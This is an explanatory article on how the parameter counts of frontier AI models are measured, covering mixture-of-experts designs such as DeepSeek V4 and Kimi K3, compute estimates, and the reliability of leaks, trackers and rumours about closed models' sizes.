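# How large are frontier AI models? Parameter counts, live data and video, and what scale says about future capability

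## What does a parameter count measure?

A large language model is a program that predicts text one small piece at a time. Services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on the most capable ones, called frontier models. Developers and journalists usually describe a model's size by its number of parameters. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that the training process adjusts and the model then uses to compute its output. Current models have billions or trillions of them.

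Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and count them, but a closed model's weights stay private, and people can use it only through a service run by its developer or a partner. The makers of the strongest models keep them closed and mostly don't state the parameter count, so outsiders rely on leaks and estimates. Open-weight models are better for learning what the count means. Those from the Chinese company DeepSeek are especially useful because it publishes the dimensions of their layers along with the weights.

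### Dense models and mixtures of experts

Models read and write tokens, which are pieces of words or, in some models, pieces of an image, a sound or a video frame. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step then transforms each token's list on its own. Both steps mostly multiply the list by large tables of weights, so the dimensions of the tables determine the parameter count. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the design of DeepSeek V4-Pro, in which the list is 7,168 numbers long. A table that turns it into a list of 3,072 numbers holds 7,168 × 3,072 weights, or about 22 million.

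A dense model uses all of its weights for every token. Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights.

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model splits the feed-forward step into many smaller blocks that sit side by side, which engineers call experts, and adds a small router that chooses among them. V4-Pro has 61 layers with 384 such experts in each. When a token arrives at a layer, the router computes a score for each expert from the token's current list of numbers and sends the token to the six with the highest scores. The layer then adds up their outputs, weighted by score, together with the output of one shared expert that every token visits. The next layer has its own router and its own 384 experts, so two neighbouring words can take quite different paths through the model. (In the first three layers a fixed formula based on the token's identity makes the choice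 instead.)

The word "expert" is a little misleading, since nobody assigns the blocks a subject. During training, the model learns which tokens to send to each expert. Developers intervene mainly to spread the tokens evenly, because an expert that rarely receives one takes up memory but contributes little.

According to V4-Pro's published dimensions, each expert consists of three tables of 22 million weights, or 66 million in all. With 385 experts in each of 61 layers, the experts hold about 1.55 trillion of the model's 1.6 trillion parameters. Each token uses only seven experts per layer, or 28 billion weights across all layers. The attention tables and other parts that every token uses bring the total per token to 49 billion.

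V4-Pro has at least two sizes. It stores 1.6 trillion total parameters and uses 49 billion active parameters, or 3.1% of the total, to process each token. Raschka's *Percent Active Parameters per Token* lists 75 MoE models with active shares from 2.9% to 20.8%, and half of them activate 5.5% or less. When a headline gives one parameter count for an MoE model, it is almost always the total.

### What the total governs

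The total parameter count determines how much memory a model needs. The size in bytes is the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight. V4-Pro would take 3.2 terabytes at 16 bits per weight, a common format, and 0.8 terabytes at 4 bits. Each token uses about 3% of the weights, but all of them have to be available because the next token may need any of the other experts.

Quantisation means storing each weight with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. This saves memory and leaves the parameter count unchanged, but it requires rounding the weights. Four bits can distinguish only sixteen values, so small blocks of weights share a scale factor that stretches those values over the block's range. DeepSeek rounds V4's expert weights this way during the later stages of training, so that the model adapts to the loss of precision before anyone uses it.

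The download sizes roughly match the arithmetic. *DeepSeek V4* (Willison, 2026) lists V4-Pro at 865 gigabytes and the smaller V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, at 160. At exactly 4 bits per weight, they would be 800 and 142 gigabytes. Much of the excess comes from the scale factors, which add about a quarter of a bit per weight. DeepSeek also keeps the weights outside the experts at higher precision.

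Quantisation can also make an automatic parameter count too low. NVIDIA (2026) published a 4-bit version of V4-Flash on Hugging Face, the site where most developers post open weights. NVIDIA's description lists 284 billion parameters, but the site's counter on the same page shows 167 billion, probably because software packs two 4-bit weights into one 8-bit slot and the counter counts slots. NVIDIA ran four benchmarks before and after the conversion, and no score changed by more than 0.7 percentage points. These results are weaker evidence that rounding is harmless than they appear to be, because the experts in DeepSeek's original release were already at 4 bits.

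The total parameter count also seems to determine much of what a model can recall without looking it up, though the evidence for this is looser than for its effect on how much memory the model needs. *DeepSeek-V4* compares the smaller V4-Flash with the larger V4-Pro straight after their main training. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, V4-Flash scores 30.1% and V4-Pro 55.2%. On FACTS Parametric, which also tests recall, they score 33.9% and 62.6%. But on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems, they are less than a point apart, at 86.9% and 87.5%.

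V4-Pro also has nearly four times as many active parameters as V4-Flash, so comparing the two can't separate the effects of total and active size. DeepSeek's later V4.1-Flash allows a closer test because its active count is near V4-Flash's but it stores about twice as many weights. It scores 42.3% on SimpleQA Verified, about halfway between V4-Flash and V4-Pro, according to the copy of DeepSeek's results in AMAImedia's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*. But DeepSeek also trained it on more data and gave it an extra memory, described below, so we can't attribute the whole gain to its larger total. V4-Flash also slightly outscores DeepSeek's older V3.2 on both recall tests with less than half the weights, which is evidence that more parameters let a model store more facts, but how well it uses that capacity depends on training.

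### What the active count governs

Processing a token takes about 2N operations, where N is the number of active parameters, meaning the weights used for that token. Each one is used in one multiplication and one addition.

Training takes more computation than running the model because the computer must also work backwards from each prediction error to find how each weight and intermediate result contributed to it. This backward pass takes about 4N operations per token, twice as many as the forward pass, which brings the total to 6N. As in the forward pass, N counts active parameters rather than total parameters. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND floating-point operations (FLOP), a quantity called the model's training compute. For V4-Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, this is 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

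Applied to a dense model and to both V4 siblings, the rules give the following:

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek V4-Flash | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 405 billion | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Active parameters | 405 billion | 13 billion | 49 billion |
| Memory at 4 bits per weight | 0.20 TB | 0.14 TB | 0.8 TB |
| Operations per token (2N) | 810 billion | 26 billion | 98 billion |
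| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 32 trillion | 33 trillion |
| Training compute (6ND) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

A model with more parameters can use less computation. V4-Pro has four times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B but needs about an eighth of the arithmetic per token. DeepSeek trained it on twice as much text with about a quarter of the compute.

Both rules are approximations. The attention step also compares each token with earlier ones, and that work grows with the length of the text, whatever the number of weights. It adds little for short texts but can far exceed the rest of the computation for very long ones. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% of the operations per token that V3.2 needs (counted in equivalent 8-bit operations), although its active parameter count is a third higher. DeepSeek redesigned the attention step between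 the two models. The 6ND rule covers only the main training run. To finish V4, DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models and distilled their skills into a single one, and the 9.7 × 10²⁴ figure excludes all of that work.

### Where two numbers are not enough

In September 2026 DeepSeek (2026) announced V4.1-Flash with two active parameter counts, 8 billion for input and 16 billion for output. To process a prompt, a model only has to store the intermediate results needed for later tokens, called the key-value cache. In most designs each layer computes its part of the cache from its own state, so every layer has to run. V4.1-Flash has 40 layers, and the upper 20 derive their long-range cache from the output of layer 20. The model therefore runs only the lower 20 layers for nearly all of the prompt, as vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* explains, but runs all 40 to generate output.

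By the 2N rule, the model uses 16 billion operations for each token it reads and 32 billion for each token it writes. A program that reads long files and writes short answers will average close to 16 billion per token. The higher figure is the right one for training compute, because the model has to predict at every token during training.

The total for V4.1-Flash also needs qualifying. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) gives 552 billion "backbone" parameters and, separately, 196 billion in a lookup memory named Engram. The model takes the last two, three or four tokens, converts them by a fixed formula into an address in a very large table, and fetches the numbers stored there. Fetching takes almost no arithmetic. Because the addresses depend only on the text, the system can work them out in advance and fetch the entries from a server's ordinary memory, which is far cheaper than the memory on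 a GPU, the chip that runs the model.

LMSYS (2026) ran the model on four GPUs with the Engram tables in ordinary memory. It ran at comparable speed and had room for 36% more cache. About a quarter of the model's 748 billion weights therefore need not occupy GPU memory, which makes the total parameter count a less reliable guide to the hardware a model needs. The share of parameters that are active also depends on whether Engram is counted. It is 2.9% of the backbone alone and 2.1% of the total with Engram included.

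Published totals also vary in whether they include smaller parts. Models that accept images have a vision encoder, a separate network that turns pictures into tokens. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* usually describes only the part that handles text, but its figure of 29.6 billion parameters for one Meta model includes the encoder. Many models also have a drafter, a few extra layers that predict several tokens ahead so that the main model can check the predictions in one pass. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* puts the July 2026 update of V4-Flash at 284 billion parameters, or 304 billion with its optional drafter.

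Something similar probably happened to V4-Pro. SemiAnalysis records 1.6 trillion parameters for the April preview and 1.7 trillion for the August release, with 49 billion active. The download grew only from 865 to 893 gigabytes, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)* (Willison, 2026). A drafter of a few layers would be about the right size to explain the increase. When two totals for the same model differ by 5 or 10%, the first thing to check is which parts each total includes.

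Some recent models use the same weights more than once per token, so they do more arithmetic than their number of active weights suggests. GLM-5.4, a model of about 750 billion parameters from November 2026, sends each token through 28 of its 78 layers twice. Inkling 2 Mini, from the same month, runs its middle 12 layers three times. It stores 26.4 billion weights and uses 3.4 billion different ones for each token, but Raschka counts 5.4 billion uses of a weight per token because many are reused. Its memory depends on the 26.4 billion stored weights, and its arithmetic depends on the 5.4 billion uses. "Active parameters" would normally mean the 3.4 billion, which understates the work per token by more than a third.

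## Which frontier models have a published parameter count?

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any other model with public weights. The table compares it with other large models whose developers had published a size by the end of November 2026. If a model's weights are private, outsiders can't count its parameters and have to trust the developer's number.

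| Model | Developer | Date | Total | Active | Active share | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI (US) | May 2020 | 175 billion | 175 billion | 100% | Private |
| PaLM | Google (US) | Apr 2022 | 540 billion | 540 billion | 100% | Private |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | Jul 2024 | 405 billion | 405 billion | 100% | Released |
| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek (China) | Dec 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% | Released |
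| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI (China) | Jul 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% | Released |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba (China) | Sep 2025 | 1 trillion | Not published | – | Private |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek (China) | Apr 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% | Released |
| Inkling | Thinking Machines Lab (US) | Jul 2026 | 975 billion | 41 billion | 4.2% | Released |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) | Jul 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% | Released |
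| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba (China) | Aug 2026 | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 4.0% | Released (text only) |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta (US) | Oct 2026 | 816 billion | 42 billion | 5.1% | Released |
| Trillion-parameter MoE | Mistral (France) | Oct 2026 | 1 trillion | 52 billion | 5.2% | Released |
| 1.6-trillion-parameter MoE | Meituan (China) | Nov 2026 | 1.6 trillion | about 48 billion | 3% | Released |

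The figures for DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 come from their developers' documents: the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) and Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*. The figures for Llama 3.1 come from Meta's report, as quoted by Tramel (2026). Those for Inkling and for the Meta, Mistral and Meituan models come from Raschka's gallery.

Llama 3.1 405B is in the table because it is the largest dense model in either Tramel's list or Raschka's. Arctic, an open-weight MoE model that the data company Snowflake released three months before Llama, has more total parameters. Tramel lists it at 480 billion total and 17 billion active.

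### Announcements and releases

Moonshot AI stated in its July 16 launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to release the weights by July 27. The figure was only a claim until the weights appeared on July 26. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on model design by outside researchers, uses the released configuration file to describe the architecture, which has 93 layers and sends each token to 16 of 896 experts. These details match Moonshot's model card.

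Alibaba used to publish the sizes of its largest models but not their weights, as with Qwen3-Max. Alibaba (2026) announced Qwen3.8-Max on August 3 with 2.4 trillion parameters, and The Decoder reported that 95 billion are active. The weights followed within a week, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, so this was the first Max model that outsiders could download. The downloadable version handles only text, while the original also accepts images. A figure of 3.5 trillion for Qwen 3.8 has also circulated, but it conflicts with Alibaba's figure.

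MiniMax, another Chinese developer, reportedly planned a model with 2.7 trillion parameters. The largest MiniMax models in Raschka's gallery, including one from October 2026, have 428 billion. The gallery is incomplete (it also lacks Qwen3.8-Max), so the larger model's absence doesn't show that MiniMax never released it. The 2.7 trillion figure doesn't belong in the table until someone can point to the weights.

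New versions of a model often have the same number of parameters as the original. Kimi K2.5, K2.6 and K2.7 Code all have one trillion, like K2. Moonshot trained K3 further to make K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, and the American company Fireworks did the same to make Ember-1. Both have K3's 2.8 trillion parameters.

### Counting DeepSeek V3

Checking a model's total parameter count requires the dimensions of each table of weights and the number of copies of each table. DeepSeek V3 is a good example because its technical report gives nearly all of these figures, and *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (Zhang and Su, 2025) counts the model's parameters layer by layer.

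V3 has 61 layers and represents each token as a list of 7,168 numbers. The first three layers are dense. Each of the other 58 has 256 experts for the router to choose from, plus a shared one. An expert consists of three tables of 7,168 × 2,048 weights, or 44.0 million in all. The experts therefore hold

58 × 257 × 3 × 7,168 × 2,048 ≈ 656.5 billion weights.

The remaining 14.6 billion weights are outside the experts. Each layer's attention step has 187.1 million, of which 117.4 million are in the table that combines the results of its 128 attention heads, the parallel units that compare tokens. Each of the three dense layers also has a feed-forward step, wider than a single expert, with 3 × 7,168 × 18,432 weights, or 396.4 million. An input table turns each of the 129,280 tokens in the model's vocabulary into a list of 7,168 numbers. An output table of the same size turns the final list into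 a score for every possible next token.

The active count uses the same dimensions. In each layer, a token passes through eight experts chosen by the router and one shared expert, so the first line of the calculation counts 9 experts instead of 257. Every token also passes through all of the attention and dense layers, and it uses only one row of the input table but the whole output table.

| Part of DeepSeek V3 | Copies × weights in each | Stored | Used per token |
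|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 58 × 257 × 44.0 million | 656.5 billion | 23.0 billion |
| Attention | 61 × 187.1 million | 11.4 billion | 11.4 billion |
| Dense feed-forward steps | 3 × 396.4 million | 1.2 billion | 1.2 billion |
| Routers | 58 × 1.8 million | 0.1 billion | 0.1 billion |
| Input table | 1 × 926.7 million | 0.9 billion | Almost none |
| Output table | 1 × 926.7 million | 0.9 billion | 0.9 billion |
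| Total | | 671.0 billion | 36.6 billion |

Both sums agree with DeepSeek's published figures of 671 billion total and 37 billion active parameters. The experts make up 98% of the stored weights but only 63% of the active ones, so the active share of all weights (5.5%) is higher than the share of experts used for each token (9 of 257, or 3.5%).

Whether the input table is counted can change the active count by nearly a billion parameters. In its documentation of the weight files, DeepSeek gave an active count of 36.7 billion, which it said included 0.9 billion for each of the two vocabulary tables, but counting both in full gives 37.6 billion. The documentation's change log (DeepSeek, 2024) records a fix to the calculation of active parameters. Leaving out the input table is better for estimating computation, since fetching one row takes almost no arithmetic.

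The download size provides a separate check on the parameter count. Willison's *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3-Base* put the model at 685 billion parameters and 687.9 gigabytes before DeepSeek had published a model card. The two numbers nearly match, as expected, because V3 stores most of its weights at 8 bits, or one byte, each. DeepSeek explains in its model card that the total is higher than its headline count of 671 billion because the files also include a 14-billion-parameter module that predicts additional tokens.

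The same method works for Kimi K3, even though its model card omits some of the dimensions. One of its 93 layers is dense, which leaves 92 with 896 experts each. K3 compresses each token's list from 7,168 to 3,584 numbers before sending it to the experts, which makes their tables smaller. The experts hold

92 × 896 × 3 × 3,584 × 3,072 ≈ 2.72 trillion weights.

The number of remaining weights follows from the published active count. Each token uses 16 of the 896 experts in each layer, and across all layers these hold 48.6 billion weights. Moonshot gives 104 billion active parameters, so the parts that every token uses must hold about 55 billion. Adding these to the 2.72 trillion in the experts gives 2.78 trillion, which rounds to the published 2.8 trillion.

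Released weights show how many parameters a model has, but not how many tokens it was trained on. An estimate of training compute for V3 or K3 therefore depends partly on the token count the developer reports.

### Why the largest checkable models are Chinese

The table shows which developers let outsiders count their models' parameters, and it may omit the largest models. At least six Chinese companies have released weights for models with a trillion parameters or more: Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meituan, Xiaomi and Ant Group, which makes the Ling models. Raschka's gallery has only two models of that size from outside China: Mistral's and Ember-1, which Fireworks built from Kimi K3. South Korea's A.X K2 has 688 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active, according to *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026).

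The totals are large partly because of cost, since extra experts add hardly any arithmetic per token. By the 6ND rule, V3's main training run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of the compute for Llama 3.1 405B, although V3 has two-thirds more parameters. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million GPU hours, which would cost $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. That figure leaves out earlier research and test runs, so developing the model cost DeepSeek much more.

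US export rules limit which chips Chinese companies can buy. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 NVIDIA H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market, with slower connections between chips. An MoE model makes good use of limited computing power, but its experts are spread over many machines, so tokens have to be sent between them. To reduce this traffic, DeepSeek divided each layer's experts among 64 GPUs in eight servers and sent each token to at most four of them.

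A.X K2's designers faced a similar trade-off. They set a target for total parameters based on the computation they had available, then raised the number of experts per layer from 192 to 256 while keeping the active count at 33 billion. So limited computing power can lead developers in other countries to build large, sparse models too, though it doesn't explain why they publish the weights.

Competition probably explains more of that. In *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*, Chang (2026) attributed the Chinese push to lower costs and investor interest, and noted that the companies still compete hard on price. The article appeared in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. Chang also cited a report by the brokerage Donghai Securities that said Chinese developers were moving quickly to trillion-parameter models fully adapted to domestic chips.

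The companies also compete on size. In its launch post for K3, Moonshot boasted that its models had been the largest open ones for nine of the previous twelve months. Alibaba released the Qwen3.8-Max weights about two weeks after Moonshot released the K3 weights.

Moonshot says it aims to make frontier AI openly available for research and further development. It may also lose less business by releasing the weights than one might expect, because few customers have the hardware to run K3. The weights take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators (GPUs or similar chips). Many customers will therefore pay Moonshot or another host to run the model. Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens, or $0.30 for cached input, and $15 per million output tokens. It also acknowledges that K3 trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, so it has less of a lead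 to protect by keeping the weights secret.

Another attraction of open weights for customers outside the United States is that a developer can't take them back once they have been downloaded, whereas it can withdraw a hosted service. In June 2026, Chang reported, Anthropic suspended global access to its Mythos and Fable models after the US government imposed export controls.

### Leading models without a published count

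The three companies with the strongest models have not published parameter counts for their current flagships, which are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google's Gemini 4. Anthropic and OpenAI also have not published counts for the four closed models that Moonshot compared with K3 at launch, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

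OpenAI and Google publish sizes for their open-weight models, but these are much smaller. Raschka lists OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B at 117 billion total and 5.1 billion active parameters, and the largest of Google's Gemma 4 models has 30.7 billion. In March 2024, Elon Musk's xAI released the weights of Grok-1, which has 314 billion parameters. Readers can't infer the size of a company's best closed model from these numbers, because its open and closed models can have quite different designs and budgets. Chang described Mythos and Fable as having an estimated size in the trillions of parameters, but didn't say who made the estimate.

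## What has been said about the size of closed models, and by whom?

OpenAI published the size of GPT-3 in 2020 but withheld the size of GPT-4 in 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* gives two reasons for withholding the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset and training method: "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". A rival who knew all these details could copy OpenAI's approach without paying for the failed experiments. OpenAI didn't explain the safety reason, but presumably it didn't want to help others build equally capable models. It promised to share more with outside parties who could advise it on weighing these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

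The report still contains a chart of GPT-4's prediction error against training compute. OpenAI included it to show that it had predicted this error from much smaller models. The compute axis is scaled so that GPT-4 equals 1, so readers can see the shape of the trend but not how much compute GPT-4 used.

*Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) nevertheless used the chart to estimate GPT-4's size. It assumed that a 2020 scaling law still held and that error on computer code, which the chart measures, was comparable to error on ordinary language. The estimate was about 17 trillion parameters and 28 trillion training tokens, although the largest dataset reported until then had 1.4 trillion tokens. The leaked parameter count that most people now use is about a tenth as large.

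### What the developers disclose now

Developers usually release a new model with a system card, a document that mostly describes safety tests. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the newsletter article *Behold Mythos!* listed their parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. Anthropic's card for the earlier Mythos Preview did include a section on training, with headings for the data, the crowd workers and the usage policy.

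Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of a single model with different safeguards, so they should have the same number of parameters. A rumour that Mythos is much larger than the Fable of the same version is therefore probably wrong.

OpenAI has disclosed that it trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*. The number of GPUs limits the training compute but doesn't determine the model's size, because OpenAI could have used the same compute to train a larger model on less data or a smaller model on more data. Readers also can't infer from the GPU count how many inactive experts the model stores.

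Google has confirmed that Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2.5 Pro are mixture-of-experts (MoE) models. It hasn't disclosed the total or active parameter counts of Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to *The LLM Parameter Lie* (2026), a newsletter article.

### The GPT-4 leak

The usual figure for GPT-4 is 1.76 trillion parameters, often rounded to 1.8 trillion. *The LLM Parameter Lie* attributes it to architecture details that leaked through the research firm SemiAnalysis. According to the leak, GPT-4 has 16 experts and uses two of them for each token, which makes about 280 billion parameters active. GPT-4 would then use 16% of its parameters for each token, several times the share used by the largest open-weight models of 2026.

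A leak this detailed can be tested for consistency. 钛媒体's *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里*, an August 2026 article on the Chinese technology site TMTPost, puts GPT-4's training compute at about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and its hardware at 25,000 NVIDIA A100 GPUs for nearly 100 days. With 280 billion active parameters, the 6ND rule then implies

2.1 × 10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 280 billion) ≈ 12.5 trillion training tokens.

An A100 can do at most 312 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. In 100 days, 25,000 of them could do 6.7 × 10²⁵ operations, so the training run would have used about 31% of their theoretical maximum. That is believable, since large runs lose much of their time moving data between chips and recovering from faults.

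The numbers are consistent with each other, but this is weaker support than it seems, because they may all come from the same leak and anyone who understood the arithmetic could have invented a consistent set. OpenAI hasn't confirmed them. The leak is still better evidence than a bare parameter count, because it describes a particular design whose details could have conflicted. It makes a total between one and two trillion parameters the most likely size for GPT-4, though it provides little evidence about the models OpenAI has trained since.

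### Trackers and research papers

Many figures for newer models come from trackers, which are public lists of models and their properties. The best known is the *Models Table* on LifeArchitect.ai, which covers more than 800 models. Its maintainer, Alan Thompson, lists a model's size even when the developer hasn't published it.

Thompson (2026) explains the method on a separate page. Italics mark the estimates, and an estimate of 2 trillion parameters means a range of roughly 1 to 3 trillion. Thompson estimates sizes by comparing prices, benchmark scores, the chips available to each developer and the published sizes of open-weight models. Thompson also uses rumours and private conversations with people at the labs.

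The ranges and italics are easily lost when someone copies a number from the table. It lists 5 trillion parameters for Claude Opus 4.8, which is a guess that could be wrong by half, and 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is a count that anyone can check. The two numbers look equally reliable in an article that quotes both.

As evidence of accuracy, Thompson cites estimates of 3 trillion parameters for both Grok 3 and Grok 4, which matched the figure Elon Musk, the head of xAI, gave in November 2025. Thompson counts two matches, but Musk said both models were based on the same 3-trillion-parameter model, so there was only one size to guess. It was still a good guess, and closer than the 1.7 trillion that the newsletter article *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* gave for Grok 4 when it came out.

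Some other entries are harder to accept. The table lists Claude Opus 4 at 6 trillion parameters but Opus 4.1 at 5 trillion. Minor updates rarely change the parameter count, so the difference more likely reflects a change in the estimate than in the model.

Research papers can make such estimates look more official. In December 2024, Ben Abacha and colleagues from Microsoft and the University of Washington published MEDEC, a test of whether language models can find errors in clinical notes. For context, they listed the models' parameter counts, including about 300 billion for OpenAI's o1-preview, 200 billion for GPT-4o, 8 billion for GPT-4o mini and 175 billion for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They noted that most were estimates.

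The Microsoft researchers were studying medical errors. Nothing about that work required access to OpenAI's files, and they certainly had no special access to Anthropic's. But because Microsoft is a close partner of OpenAI, readers could easily mistake these figures for inside information. *The LLM Parameter Lie*, for example, attributes the o1-preview figure to "Microsoft research estimates".

MEDEC's numbers may have come from a tracker. The *Models Table* cites MEDEC as evidence that Microsoft trusts its data, and the two give the same figures for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The table gives different figures for the other two models, 200 billion parameters for o1-preview and 400 billion for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so either at least some of MEDEC's numbers came from elsewhere or Thompson has changed the table since. MEDEC can't confirm a tracker's estimate unless its own number was derived independently.

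### One trillion for Claude Sonnet and five trillion for Opus

The claim that Claude Sonnet has 1 trillion parameters and Claude Opus 5 trillion spread in April 2026 because of a remark by Musk. He runs xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, and has no obvious access to Anthropic's model files. People still took the numbers seriously, perhaps because he knows the size of xAI's models.

The figure for Opus predates Musk's remark. On March 2, *The LLM Parameter Lie* reported that LifeArchitect.ai had put Claude Opus 4.6 at roughly 5 trillion parameters in February and described it as an MoE model. The earliest traceable source is therefore a tracker's estimate, which by Thompson's own rule of thumb could mean anything from about 2.5 to 7.5 trillion. The *Models Table* also lists 1 trillion for Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, but it is less clear whether that entry came before the remark.

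Musk may have repeated the tracker's numbers, heard similar ones from people who had worked at Anthropic, or estimated them from what it costs xAI to run its own models. His remark would add much to the evidence only if he had inside information. Since we don't know whether he did, it is safer to count the tracker and Musk as one source.

Thompson also supports the Opus figure by citing the researcher Bojie Li, who estimated that Opus 4.6 has 5.3 trillion parameters based on how many obscure facts the model can state correctly. But Li's method gives 1.4 trillion for Opus 4, and even its upper limit of 4.2 trillion is well below the 6 trillion in the tracker. That disagreement makes the agreement on Opus 4.6 less convincing.

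### Suppliers and anonymous sources

A company that runs a model for its developer has to fit the weights into its machines' memory, so it should have a good idea of the model's size. In May 2026 an X user, Zephyr (2026), quoted a supplier as saying it was "serving trillion parameter models that are internal for OpenAI today". The supplier added that it was running GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Backlist, a daily ranking of posts on X, carried the quotation without naming the speaker or the company.

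Even if the quotation is accurate, "trillion parameter" is a broad class that could include a model with one trillion parameters or one with four. It also isn't clear whether the speaker meant that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 were the trillion-parameter models. A supplier also has a commercial reason to mention size, because it wants customers to know that its hardware can handle the largest models. The remark is reasonable evidence that OpenAI used at least one model with a trillion or more parameters, but not of much else.

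Press reports with anonymous sources can be more reliable than posts on X, because the reporters know who their sources are and can compare their accounts. On August 1, 2026, The Information described OpenAI's plans for a new model family called Astra, citing three people briefed on the plans. According to the passage quoted in Thompson's *GPT 6* (2026), OpenAI had shown policymakers in Washington how several Astra agents could work together on hard problems. The reporters also said what they hadn't been able to learn, including when OpenAI planned to release the model.

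OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about a month later, so the sources were right about the name, but the quoted passage doesn't give a parameter count. People who attend a briefing see demonstrations and hear about release plans, and few would need to know how many parameters the model has. A parameter count from such a source deserves less confidence than a product name, unless the report explains how the source learned it.

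### Ten trillion for GPT-6

By mid-August 2026, Chinese technology sites were reporting that GPT-6 would have 10 trillion parameters. The 钛媒体 article of August 11 opens with this figure but describes it only as a rumour. It also gives an estimate of 8 trillion parameters for Mythos 5, which it calls an OpenAI model in one place and "Claude Mythos 5" in another, and repeats the doubtful figure of 3.5 trillion for Qwen 3.8.

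The article is just as loose with its main number. It starts with a rumour of 10 trillion parameters, then discusses what OpenAI was trying to prove by announcing that number, and later says that Astra hasn't reached it. It gives no evidence that OpenAI announced any number.

A day earlier, 新智元's *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布* (2026) had carried the same figure in its headline. It identifies Astra as GPT-6 and attributes the claim that OpenAI would release it in August to an X account called ChrisGPT. It attributes the size, "about 10T", to several unnamed people who had leaked details in July. It also describes the previous model as having about 4 trillion tokens, when the rumour was about parameters.

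In one of the July leaks, the X account @synthwavedd wrote on July 8 that GPT-6 would use a new and "significantly larger" base model than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, whose base, code-named Spud, had about 4 trillion parameters. KOCPC's *GPT-6 Could Launch by End of Month* (2026) reproduces the visible part of the post, which gives no size for GPT-6. The article also mentions 10 trillion parameters, but for a Grok model that Musk said xAI was training.

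The 10 trillion figure for GPT-6 therefore traces back to unnamed people in July. Someone may have had real information about GPT-6, or the number may have moved from one model to another as the stories spread. It was already linked to Musk's Grok, and the *Models Table* already listed it for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, while commentators were describing GPT-6 as OpenAI's answer to Mythos. A round number already linked to two competing models would also be easy to guess.

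According to IT之家's *AI竞赛升温* (2026), @synthwavedd wrote on August 26 that OpenAI had finished the main training of Bel, a model with more than 10 trillion parameters and the direct successor of Doug. *GPT 6* gives Doug as the code name of GPT-6 Astra and Bel as the expected base of a later version. If that is right, the figure of more than 10 trillion refers to the model after Astra. But 新智元 had described Astra and Doug as two separate models, so the sources disagree on which model each name refers to.

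In an August 25 analysis, also quoted in *GPT 6*, SemiAnalysis said that OpenAI's new chips would be useful for "future 10–20 trillion parameter models". This suggests that SemiAnalysis expected models of that size, but it doesn't show that OpenAI had already built one.

Even if the rumoured total of 10 trillion parameters is correct, it isn't enough to work out how much computation went into GPT-6. 钛媒体 assumes that such a model would have 1 trillion active parameters and train on 15 trillion tokens, which gives 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If it had the same active share as Kimi K3, 3.7%, it would have 370 billion active parameters, and training on the same amount of data would take only 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The article's estimate of a hundred million dollars or more in computing costs therefore depends on a guess about active parameters as well as the rumoured total.

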